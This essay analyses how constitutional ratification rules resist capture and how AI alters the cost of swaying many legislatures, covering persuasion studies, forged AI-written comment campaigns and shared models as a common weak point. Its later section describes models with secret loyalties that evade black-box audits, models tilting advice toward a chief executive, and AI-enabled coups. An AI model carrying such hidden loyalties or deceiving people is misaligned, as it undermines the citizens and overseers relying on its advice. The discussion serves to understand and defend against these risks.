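Each EU member decides for itself whether its parliament or its voters will ratify a change to the main treaties. In 2004 the member governments signed a treaty establishing a constitution for Europe. Most members ratified it and Spain's voters approved it, but 54.7% of French voters rejected it on 29 May 2005, and 61.5% of Dutch voters rejected it three days later.

The European Commission then paid for polls that asked people to explain in their own words why they had voted No. Many French voters cited unemployment and the economy, or the national government, which the treaty didn't control. Other voters objected to losing national sovereignty, which was closer to the treaty's subject.

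European leaders abandoned the text and put most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, which they signed in December 2007. They removed the references to a flag and an anthem to make it look less like a constitution, and governments avoided referendums wherever they could. France and the Netherlands ratified through their parliaments. The governments picked the bodies most likely to agree, as Congress did when it chose state conventions to repeal Prohibition in 1933, but they moved the decision away from voters.

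Only Ireland had to hold a referendum on the Lisbon Treaty. On 12 June 2008, 53.4% voted No. About 862,000 No votes, from fewer than 0.2% of the EU's nearly 500 million people, were enough to stop the treaty. The other governments promised Ireland that the treaty wouldn't affect its neutrality, taxes or abortion law, and that each country would keep a member of the European Commission. Ireland voted again on 2 October 2009, and 67.1% voted Yes. The promises may have changed minds, but so may the banking crisis that struck Ireland between the two votes.

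The smallest electorate is the easiest target for a faction trying to block a change. But the block lasts only until the other side calls another vote, and governments that want a treaty can usually wait a year to do that.

### A president, a monarch or a court

Requiring one person's consent gives a faction an easy way to block ratification. In Guyana, parliament unanimously passed an amendment against discrimination based on sexual orientation, but the president refused to sign it under pressure from Christian groups, and it lapsed after the six months the constitution allowed. Václav Klaus, the Czech president, held up the Lisbon Treaty for months after both chambers of his parliament had approved it. He was the last leader to sign, on 3 November 2009, after obtaining the promise of an exemption for his country.

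Under the absorption rule, a president from the majority party usually adds nothing. A monarch is independent of the parties but has little public support to rely on in a dispute. In 2008 Luxembourg's grand duke refused to approve a law allowing euthanasia, so parliament amended the constitution to take away his power to refuse.

Some courts have made themselves consenting bodies. India's Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that parliament could not use amendments to destroy the constitution's basic features, even though Indira Gandhi's party had won a large majority on a promise to weaken the court. The judges take office at different times, so a faction that wins one election can't replace them all at once, but it may be able to remove their power over amendments. Slovakia's Constitutional Court struck down an amendment on judges' qualifications in January 2019. In December 2020 parliament ended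 the court's power to review amendments, with the votes of 91 of its 150 members, one more than necessary.

### When one state could block everything

The unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation kept Congress from gaining the power to tax. In February 1781 Congress asked the states for permission to collect a 5% duty on imports to pay its war debts. Almost all had agreed when Rhode Island's assembly refused in November 1782, objecting that the tax would fall hardest on trading states. Virginia then withdrew its consent. Congress tried again in 1783 with a duty limited to 25 years and collectors appointed by the states. This time New York, which raised much of its own revenue from imports, was the last obstacle. In 1786 it agreed only on conditions that Congress wouldn't accept.

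Rhode Island had less than 2% of the country's population. Madison complained in *Federalist* No. 40 of opposition by "a majority of one sixtieth of the people of America". Neither legislature had to be corrupt to cause the deadlock, because each was protecting its own state's interests.

In February 1787 Congress called a convention "for the sole and express purpose of revising" the Articles of Confederation. The delegates wrote a new constitution instead. Their ratification rule lowered the number of states needed from thirteen to nine and replaced the state legislatures with specially elected conventions. It bound only the states that ratified, so a state that refused could stay out but could no longer stop the others. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788. Rhode Island did not ratify until May 1790, when its convention voted 34 to 32 in favor after the US Senate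 had passed a bill to cut off the state's trade.

EU members did something similar after Britain blocked a treaty change on budget rules in December 2011. Twenty-five of the 27 governments signed a separate treaty, which took effect once twelve euro countries had ratified it.

These evasions also have a drawback, because the people who get around a rule choose what replaces it. The delegates of 1787 chose a rule that still required broad agreement, but nothing in the Articles obliged them to. Strict rules may also reduce how long a constitution lasts. Huq, in *The Function of Article V*, cites a study by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton of about 935 constitutional systems between 1789 and 2006. Half of all constitutions lasted no more than nineteen years, and rigid ones ended more often, though the easiest to amend were fragile too.

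### Change without amendment

By that measure, the US Constitution should not have lasted this long. One explanation is that Americans change it without amending it. Courts reinterpret it, Congress passes laws so important that they work like constitutional rules, and mass movements change what people accept as legitimate. The legal scholar David Strauss goes furthest, arguing that the American system would look the same today if Article V had never existed. The history of the Equal Rights Amendment gives him some support. The states didn't ratify it in time, but from 1971 the Supreme Court used the Fourteenth Amendment to strike down many laws that treated men and women differently. Congress also changed the time limit for pay discrimination claims in 2009, after Lilly Ledbetter lost a case against Goodyear because she had sued too late.

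Benz and Knüpli (2017), in *Changing Federal Constitutions*, note that when ratification fails, governments can rescue parts of the amendment through ordinary laws, policies and agreements between levels of government. A faction that loses at ratification can do the same.

Huq thinks the argument is overstated. Judges and legislators can add to a constitution fairly easily, but they struggle to remove what it plainly says. No court could give California more senators than Wyoming or abolish the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the president. He adds that informal change makes it harder to tell what the rules are, so someone who breaks one can claim to be updating it. Informal change also came too late to explain why the Constitution survived its first decades, since the Supreme Court struck down only two federal laws before the Civil War.

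His own explanation, which he offers only as a possibility, is that rigidity helped at the start. If one group could easily have demanded an amendment in its favour, others would have hesitated to invest in national parties or a national bank that depended on the existing bargain.

The reply to Strauss is strongest for rules that contain a number or a date, such as two senators for each state or two terms for a president. Those are also the rules that a faction trying to keep power would most need to change. But even these rules depend on judges who will apply them. In February 2016, 51.3% of Bolivian voters rejected an amendment that would have let President Evo Morales run again. In November 2017 the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that term limits violated his right to seek office, and he ran in 2019.

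In 2004, Ukraine's parliament amended the constitution to move some of the president's powers to the prime minister. After Viktor Yanukovych became president in 2010, he appointed four new members to the Constitutional Court, which annulled the amendment and returned those powers to the presidency. Parliament reversed this only in 2014, after mass protests had driven him out of the country.

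## How AI changes the cost of approaching every body at once

A faction that can't get what it wants from judges still needs 38 state legislatures to amend the US Constitution. Under the cost formula, each extra legislature adds protection only if winning it takes resources. People who think AI lets one actor work on every legislature at once are in effect claiming that the resources needed to win each one are falling close to zero.

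A ratification campaign has to find the legislators it can persuade, prepare texts for each state, write to legislators and voters, spend money on elections, and have people in each state capital whom legislators trust. AI has made some of this work almost free but has barely changed the rest.

### Research and drafting

AI has probably cut the cost of research more than any other campaign cost. Finding persuadable members means reading the voting records, speeches, donor lists and local press coverage of up to 7,386 legislators. At a day for each, this would take one analyst about thirty years. A language model can read the same material in days, and adding another state costs almost nothing. But it can only use what is on record. In legislatures with short sessions and few staff, many members have never spoken publicly about the amendment's subject, and committee chairs seldom put in writing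 what they want in return for letting a resolution through, so the campaign still has to ask them.

AI saves less on drafting. The convention campaigns could already copy one text into many legislatures at almost no cost, and they still struggled to get it adopted. AI can also write each state a memo on how an amendment would affect its laws.

### Messages to legislators

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could recognise machine-written mail. They sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 state legislators, some written by people and some by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Legislators were only about two percentage points less likely to answer GPT-3's emails. Models have improved greatly since then, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest. It also measured replies, which don't commit legislators to anything.

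A vote in Southern California is better evidence of influence on an actual decision. In June 2025 the board of the region's air pollution agency considered a fee on gas-powered water heaters and furnaces, which its staff had worked on for nearly two years. The agency usually gets a handful of comments on an item, but this time more than 20,000 emails against the fee came through CiviClick, which sells AI software for lobbying campaigns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). At least three people whose names were on the emails told the agency they knew nothing about them. The board rejected the fee 7 to 5.

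Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said in a sponsored interview that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". Klink had an interest in saying so, and one board member who voted no said her reason was the cost to households. It isn't clear which parts of the campaign used AI, though CiviClick advertises a tool that writes messages and varies them automatically. The stronger evidence is that people inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote.

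The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes two similar cases. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an industry group used another platform, Speak4, to send dozens of comments against clean air rules, and ten residents said the comments in their names were forged. In North Carolina, a campaign for a gas pipeline expansion used CiviClick to send emails, and some of the supposed senders told officials they had never heard of them.

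Contacting a few of the senders exposed the deception in all three places. This check takes little effort, but in Southern California the public learned the result eight months after the vote. That might be too late for an amendment, because under *Leser v. Garnett* judges would not re-examine a certified ratification.

Companies were sending fake messages in bulk before generative AI existed. In 2017 broadband companies wanted the Federal Communications Commission to drop its net neutrality rules, which required them to treat all internet traffic equally. The firms they hired flooded it with comments in the names of invented and dead people, according to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023). New York's attorney general found that the industry had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. At that price, sending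 a hundred emails to every state legislator in the country would cost about $370,000, so AI saves a national campaign little money. AI's more important effect is that it can word every message differently, so staff can no longer spot a campaign by its identical letters.

Recipients can respond by giving mass messages less weight. In *How Many Comments is a Lot*, Marcum and Paine (2026) draw on their experience of answering public comments as federal officials. They point out that the law on federal rulemaking doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that few comments in the largest batches help to improve a rule. That reasoning suits an agency, which has to answer arguments, better than a legislator, who needs votes and so cares how many people object even if their arguments are poor.

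Legislators who stop trusting their mail also hear less from real constituents and rely more on people they already know. That would help lobbyists with an office near the capitol and make each state more expensive to influence for a faction working from outside.

### Persuading voters

A campaign can also try to persuade the voters whom legislators fear. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the measured effect of television advertisements. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about ten points. AI models also changed support for a Massachusetts ballot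 measure on psychedelic drugs, which is closer to a vote on an amendment than a candidate election is.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They published their plans in advance and ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

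The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well. Members of the public had to get through a four-round tournament to count as selected persuaders. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, were each paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
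| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion depended more on the number of claims than on their accuracy, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. A faction willing to deceive therefore loses little persuasiveness by letting its AI make things up.

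AI has nearly eliminated the labour cost of persuasion. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23, while the roughly 1,900 words the AI wrote in a typical conversation would cost pennies at commercial prices. But the researchers paid participants to take part, whereas a campaign has to find voters who will spend 14 minutes chatting about a constitutional amendment, and platforms may block its accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

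The effects also fade. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their views a second time, a median of ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

How much the fading of persuasion helps the defenders depends on the kind of body that must consent. Before a referendum, a faction can hold its conversations with voters in the final week, so it hardly matters what they think ten months later. State legislatures vote on different dates over several years, so the faction would have to keep persuading the same voters. But if ratification is final, the faction can stop persuading voters in a state once that state has ratified.

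Changing people's opinions does not necessarily get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations led people to sign petitions and donate money, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. In their own fourth experiment, AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm each asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

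None of these experiments tried to change a legislator's vote. Legislators usually know more than the public about what they are voting on, hear from both sides and have a record to defend. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, which suggests that knowledge reduces the AI's advantage only a little.

### Election spending

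Reaching large numbers of voters still takes money, and AI companies' own campaign spending shows how much. Most of that spending goes through super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Quartz's *Meta's next political bet on AI will be at the state level* (2025) reported that Meta announced one for state races in September 2025, complaining of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". Meta eventually committed $65 million to four super PACs, some supporting Republicans and others Democrats, and The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* notes that state races are relatively cheap to influence. Texas Scorecard found that one of the four spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries, including about $495,000 on one candidate for statewide office.

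California's legislative races were much more expensive. Technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats* (2026). In one Assembly primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million in under two months to attack Ada Briceño, a labour leader who had been ahead in her own polls, and to promote a rival Democrat, Mark Pulido. Groups supporting her spent $500,000. She lost, and Pulido was later elected.

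At least nine Democrats with this kind of backing won seats. The campaign spent more than $5 million per winner, although some of the money went to candidates who lost. Ratifying an amendment in California takes 62 votes, 41 in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, so the campaign helped elect about a seventh of the number needed in one state. Smaller states would cost far less. A California Assembly member represents nearly half a million people, and a member of New Hampshire's House represents about 3,500.

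Helping someone win doesn't guarantee their vote. Eight of the nine are new to the legislature, so nobody knows how they will vote, and a few have promised to act as a check on AI, according to KALW's *Tech money proves effective in state elections* (2026). In Florida, the super PAC Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor. He won and then came out for state AI regulation that the PAC's funders oppose, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Spending can also backfire. In a northern California Assembly race, a political scientist told the Los Angeles Times that early attacks had made a critic of AI better known, and the technology donors' preferred candidate was trailing in the count.

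Changing who controls a legislature takes even longer. Forward Majority, a group founded in 2017 to elect Democrats to state legislatures, spent more than $33 million in 2026, according to American Journal News' *Forward Majority celebrates Democratic trifecta wins in four states* (2026). The group said it had reached a ten-year goal when Democrats won control in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Michigan and Arizona. NPR reported that the Republicans' own campaign committee blamed Republican losses on the national mood as well as heavy Democratic spending.

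AI can write and produce the advertisements, but it doesn't make airtime or postage cheaper. If all the campaigns have good advertisements, they may bid more for the same slots.

### People in the state capital

Even the campaign that flooded the Southern California agency with emails had a local consultant in charge. Meta, which has some of the world's strongest AI engineers, hired a Republican strategist and a Democratic consulting firm to run its state super PAC. These choices suggest that paid consultants still provide something in each place that software doesn't.

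Part of a lobbyist's influence comes from trust. Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations between strangers and point out that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. A committee chair who has dealt with a lobbyist for ten years knows whether the lobbyist counts votes honestly and will keep a promise. A faction could use that relationship by hiring the lobbyist, but it would have to do so in each state, and the lobbyist could refuse or tell others.

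Time also limits a campaign in each place. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people's thinking and the fixed schedules of institutions will not speed up along with technology. A legislature that meets for a few weeks a year can't ratify any sooner because a campaign's memos are ready. But these limits also hurt the defence, because legislators would have the same few weeks to understand an amendment while the campaign's software could answer every objection overnight.

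### Opponents with the same tools

An opponent can use AI to find the same wavering legislators, answer the faction's arguments and check whether constituents really wrote the emails. The persuasion experiments didn't test this, because each participant heard from only one side. In a real campaign, two persuasive systems might cancel much of each other's effect.

AI's supporters and critics have already fought this way with money. Leading the Future, whose donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, co-author of a New York law on AI safety, in a congressional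 primary. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

The faction's opponents might be able to defend themselves with a smaller model. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier study that Hackenburg led, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model for persuasion and telling it how to argue increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did, and fitting the message to the individual added little. If that still holds, a faction with the best AI systems would have only a modest lead in persuasion over opponents with ordinary ones. Its lead could be much larger in research, hacking or the number of conversations it can run at once.

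Equal AI tools can help stop a campaign only if it has opponents who notice it in time. Gregory Watson was able to revive the Twenty-seventh Amendment by writing letters because nobody opposed him. A faction with an AI advantage would do best with an amendment that sounds technical and has no organised opponents. The strongest obstacle would be thirteen legislatures with good AI systems of their own.

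### Why AI companies want a single federal rule

The companies that build AI have asked Congress to stop the states from making their own AI laws, which suggests that AI has not made it cheap to win over fifty legislatures. If it had, these companies should have been among the first to benefit.

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans in Congress tried again that November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge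 state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million on the 2026 midterms to help bring about a national framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

By late November 2026 none of this had produced a federal statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since been rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues,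 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. The bipartisan National Governors Association wants states to keep their authority over consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

Meanwhile, states kept legislating. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it. New York passed Bores's law. The industry did better in Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The replacement mainly requires companies to give notice, and a privacy group said it dropped many of the original law's safety and testing requirements.

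The companies' preference for one rule is only partial evidence that each state still costs money to influence, because the reason they give is the cost of obeying different laws. At a debate in December, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, said that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company would want a single rule for that reason even if lobbying were free. It also faces a harder task than a ratification campaign, because every state law it fails to stop applies to it, while a campaign can succeed without twelve of the states.

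Still, if software could win over legislatures cheaply, the industry would have had less reason to spend tens of millions on state races, and it might have won in Connecticut. The industry may not have tried to use its systems that way, and the models available in 2025 were weaker than today's. Public opinion was probably the larger obstacle. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. Cheap messages help least when voters already have a strong opinion, and voters don't have one on the subjects of most amendments that a faction would want.

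Congress wasn't easy to win over either, since the 99 senators who voted against the industry in 2025 came from the same states as the legislators the industry wanted to overrule. But the industry needed to succeed there only once, because Congress can override the AI laws of all fifty states with an ordinary statute. That makes Congress a valuable target for any faction that struggles in the states. Congress can't use a statute to override the states' decisions on ratification.

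## Shared AI systems as a common weak point, and the defences

All fifty legislatures could come to rely on the same few AI models for advice. A legislator can ask a model to summarise an amendment or explain its legal effects, and a voter can ask the same model whether to support it. A fault, bias or hidden instruction in that model would affect every state at once, and a faction that controlled the model wouldn't need to campaign state by state.

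Engineers call this kind of problem a common-cause failure, in which a single fault or event disables several parts meant to back one another up. A shared model would add to the correlation that weakens the 38-state requirement.

### One fault and the 38-state rule

If each state independently has a 60% chance of ratifying an amendment, the chance of reaching 38 ratifications is 1.3%. Suppose a faction tampers with a model so that every legislature using it becomes 80% likely to ratify, while the others stay at 60%.

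| Legislatures using the tampered model | Chance that at least 38 ratify |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 25 | 22% |
| 40 | 58% |
| 50 | 81% |

The twenty-point increase is invented, and the true effect of a biased adviser on a legislature could be much smaller. But the faction has to tamper with the model only once, so reaching each further legislature that adopts it takes no extra work.

The protection then depends on how many suppliers the legislatures use. In December 2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. If legislatures divided the same way, the largest supplier would serve 20 of them and the second largest 13 or 14. Either could reach enough legislatures to block an amendment. No two suppliers could reach the 38 needed to ratify one, but all three together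 could. The estimate is almost a year old and covers companies, so it's only a rough guide to legislatures.

Buyers may also not know which components their AI systems have in common. Two products from different companies can run on the same underlying model, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research suggesting that systems with shared components tend to fail the same people. Users may also reach many models through one intermediary. Tieman and Markou studied differences between 38 models and reached 29 of them through a single service, OpenRouter (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026).

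Legislators already use these systems, mostly for drafting. In Arizona, Representative Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT to help write the definition of a deepfake in a 2024 law. The city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters in 2023, and the sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2024, then announced in September 2025 that it would offer the tool to as many as 6,000 of them. None of these cases shows a model deciding how anyone votes. Legislatures like Utah's, whose members have no personal staff, have the most reason to rely on AI models.

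A hidden instruction has already reached all of one chatbot's users. In May 2025 Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed quickly because the answers were so far off topic. A slight change that affected only questions about one amendment would have been harder to notice.

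### Whether different models make different mistakes

If every legislature used the same model, its errors would be perfectly correlated across them, a point *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes about institutions in general. Using several models helps only if they fail on different questions.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Legislatures that each bought the best model available might therefore get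 less variety than if they had chosen without regard to accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use models to screen applicants for the same job, with each employer interviewing the top quarter. If twenty employers all used one model, the same 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If the employers ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would get none. With a mixture of models, about 20% got none. Using several models therefore removed most of the effect of relying on one, but it was far from equivalent to twenty independent judgements.

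Results on legal questions are similar. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority did not always choose that answer. A legislature that asks several models what an amendment would do, and accepts the majority answer, may be no safer than one that asks only the best model.

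Researchers disagree about how much of this agreement is excessive. Even unrelated models would often fail together, because some questions are hard for all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions can change drastically depending on how much agreement is assumed as the baseline. Tieman and Markou allowed for shared difficulty by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. They found that, on average, pairs of models still shared wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

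They also found a way to choose models that fail more independently. They ran the models' answers to open-ended prompts through a file-compression program, on the theory that texts produced in similar ways share patterns and so compress well together. Excess shared failure was 48% lower among the pairs of models this method rated most dissimilar than among those it rated most similar. Comparing the meaning of the answers, the more obvious test, predicted almost nothing. No one has yet tested whether a group of models picked this way gives better advice.

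If a question misleads every model, fifty offices involved in ratification get the same bad advice, whether the models fail because they share training data or because the question is hard. But a question that hard might also mislead fifty human analysts, and in that case AI would have added no new weakness.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) defends reliance on one system, arguing that a single system that combines many algorithms can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. The Colombian results suggest that simple voting isn't enough to achieve this, though a better way of combining answers might be. However, the argument is about the quality of decisions, and a faction could capture the combined system's one operator. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) is more cautious about legal institutions. It warns that if they all adopt the same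 system, they can be open to a common failure, even if that system is more accurate than its rivals.

### Secret loyalties and exclusive access

Shared mistakes help a faction only if they happen to favour it or it learns how to exploit them. A planted weakness would be more useful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Anyone attempting this today needs soldiers, officials and others, who may refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check.

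One of the report's concerns is that an AI system could have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve whoever uses it but favouring one person's interests when the stakes are high. Somebody senior enough in an AI company might be able to arrange this. If governments and businesses then adopted the system, and it helped to develop the next one, the loyalty could spread to many institutions and outlast the original model.

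The other is exclusive access. A company whose systems can do AI research may pull ahead of its competitors and keep the best systems for itself. Its leaders would then have help with planning, persuasion and hacking that nobody else could match. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) support the first part of this argument. They expect developers to use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else can, and warn that power could build up inside these companies undetected. They also acknowledge that the public knows very little about how companies use their own systems.

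Parts of the scenario have some experimental support. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that small models trained to favour a particular actor can go undetected by auditors who see only the models' answers. Models can also favour someone without tampering. In 5,757 trials, *Loyalty Capture* (2026) asked eight leading models to recommend investments for a fictional company, and the advice tilted towards the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to. A legislature's system might likewise favour its speaker. That would strengthen leaders within each state, but because their interests differ, it would push all fifty legislatures the same way only if the leaders already agreed.

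The rest is conjecture. Nobody has publicly shown that a widely used model has a secret loyalty, or that a loyalty can pass from one generation of models to the next unnoticed. No experiment has measured whether a biased model changes legislators' votes on an amendment.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the method would work on legislatures. Legislators take advice from party leaders, donors and lawyers as well as software, and an amendment that plainly gave one company or person more power would attract attention however the software summarised it. If the scheme relied on one model everywhere, a single discovery would also expose it in every state, whereas investigators would have to uncover fifty separate bribes one at a time.

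Some experts expect AI to take over much human work without letting one actor prevail over all the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "replacement doctrine" and contrasts it with a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power.

If the dominance doctrine is right, such an actor could ignore Article V. The routes to power that Davidson and colleagues describe rely mainly on armed forces, cyberattacks and the gradual weakening of institutions, and none of them requires 38 ratifications. The actor might still want an amendment afterwards, because courts and officials are used to obeying the constitutional text. Putin, for example, sought regional approval in 2020 for powers he was already in a position to keep. The amendment rule therefore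 matters most against a faction that can sway legislatures but still needs them.

### Defences

*Using different suppliers* protects better against tampering than against shared mistakes, because a hidden instruction in one company's model doesn't appear in another's. If five unrelated suppliers each served ten legislatures, tampering with one model would give the faction in the example a 5% chance instead of 81%. To reach 58%, the faction would have to tamper with four companies' models, winning over new insiders at each. Legislatures would have to check which underlying model each product uses, and ideally compare models as Tieman and Markou did. Nothing suggests that state legislatures have coordinated their purchases for this purpose.

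*A legislature's own staff and analysis* make each state harder for the faction to win, because it must then mislead people who can read the amendment for themselves. California has had a nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office since 1941, and Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding them in 1995. Brown and Garlick found that better-resourced legislatures reject more of each other's bills, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that staff make a difference. One extra analyst in every legislature, at an assumed $150,000 each, would cost $7.5 million a year. The benefit shrinks if the analysts begin by asking the same model as everyone else, so they should write down their own reading of an amendment first.

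*Disclosure of AI-written contact* probably changes little. Since 2019 California has banned the use of bots that hide their identity to influence a vote in an election, but the law doesn't cover letters to legislators. Honest groups would comply with a wider rule, but a faction willing to invent constituents would also be willing to omit the label, though the rule would give prosecutors another offence to charge. Contacting a sample of the supposed senders is more useful if staff do it before the vote, and it needs no new law. This kind of check exposed the forged emails in Southern California.

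*Waiting periods* give people time to find a fault and let the effects of persuasion fade, as they largely did within ten months in the experiments. If investigators have a 10% chance of finding a tampered model each month, they have a 72% chance of finding it within a year. Canada's general formula already imposes a year's delay in most cases, and several countries require a second vote after an election, although none adopted these rules because of AI.

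A delay before any legislature votes helps the defenders, but a long ratification period helps the campaign if each ratification is final. Delay could also help the defenders less in future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI may compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. At that speed, a year's delay would bring at least as much technological change as ten years do now, and a faction with the best systems might end the year further ahead.

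*Verified attendance and voting* stops a faction from casting votes for absent members or impersonating them on a video link. Ukraine's parliament, where members used to press the buttons of absent colleagues, introduced touch-sensitive voting buttons in 2021 to end the practice. Recording votes by name also lets anyone compare a state's record with the certificate sent to the Archivist. These measures don't help when a member sincerely believes bad advice. If many legislatures buy the same electronic voting system, that system becomes another common weak point, so each should keep a paper record that doesn't depend on it.

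*AI tools for monitoring campaigns across states* would raise the chance of exposure. Journalists tried a simpler version in 2019, when USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used computers to compare bills from every state. They found more than 10,000 that legislators had copied almost entirely from interest groups' texts. A faction could use AI to reword its texts and defeat that kind of matching, but monitors could use AI to compare meaning, donors and timing. If monitoring raised the chance of exposure from 0.5% to 2% per state, the chance of exposing a 38-state scheme would rise from 17% to 54%.

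The monitoring tool must not make the same mistakes as the models it watches. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The monitors would also need systems about as good as the faction's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties for a related reason, to prevent a concentration of power that would be hard to reverse. Stix and colleagues propose that companies tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do, which would at least let the monitors know how far behind they were.
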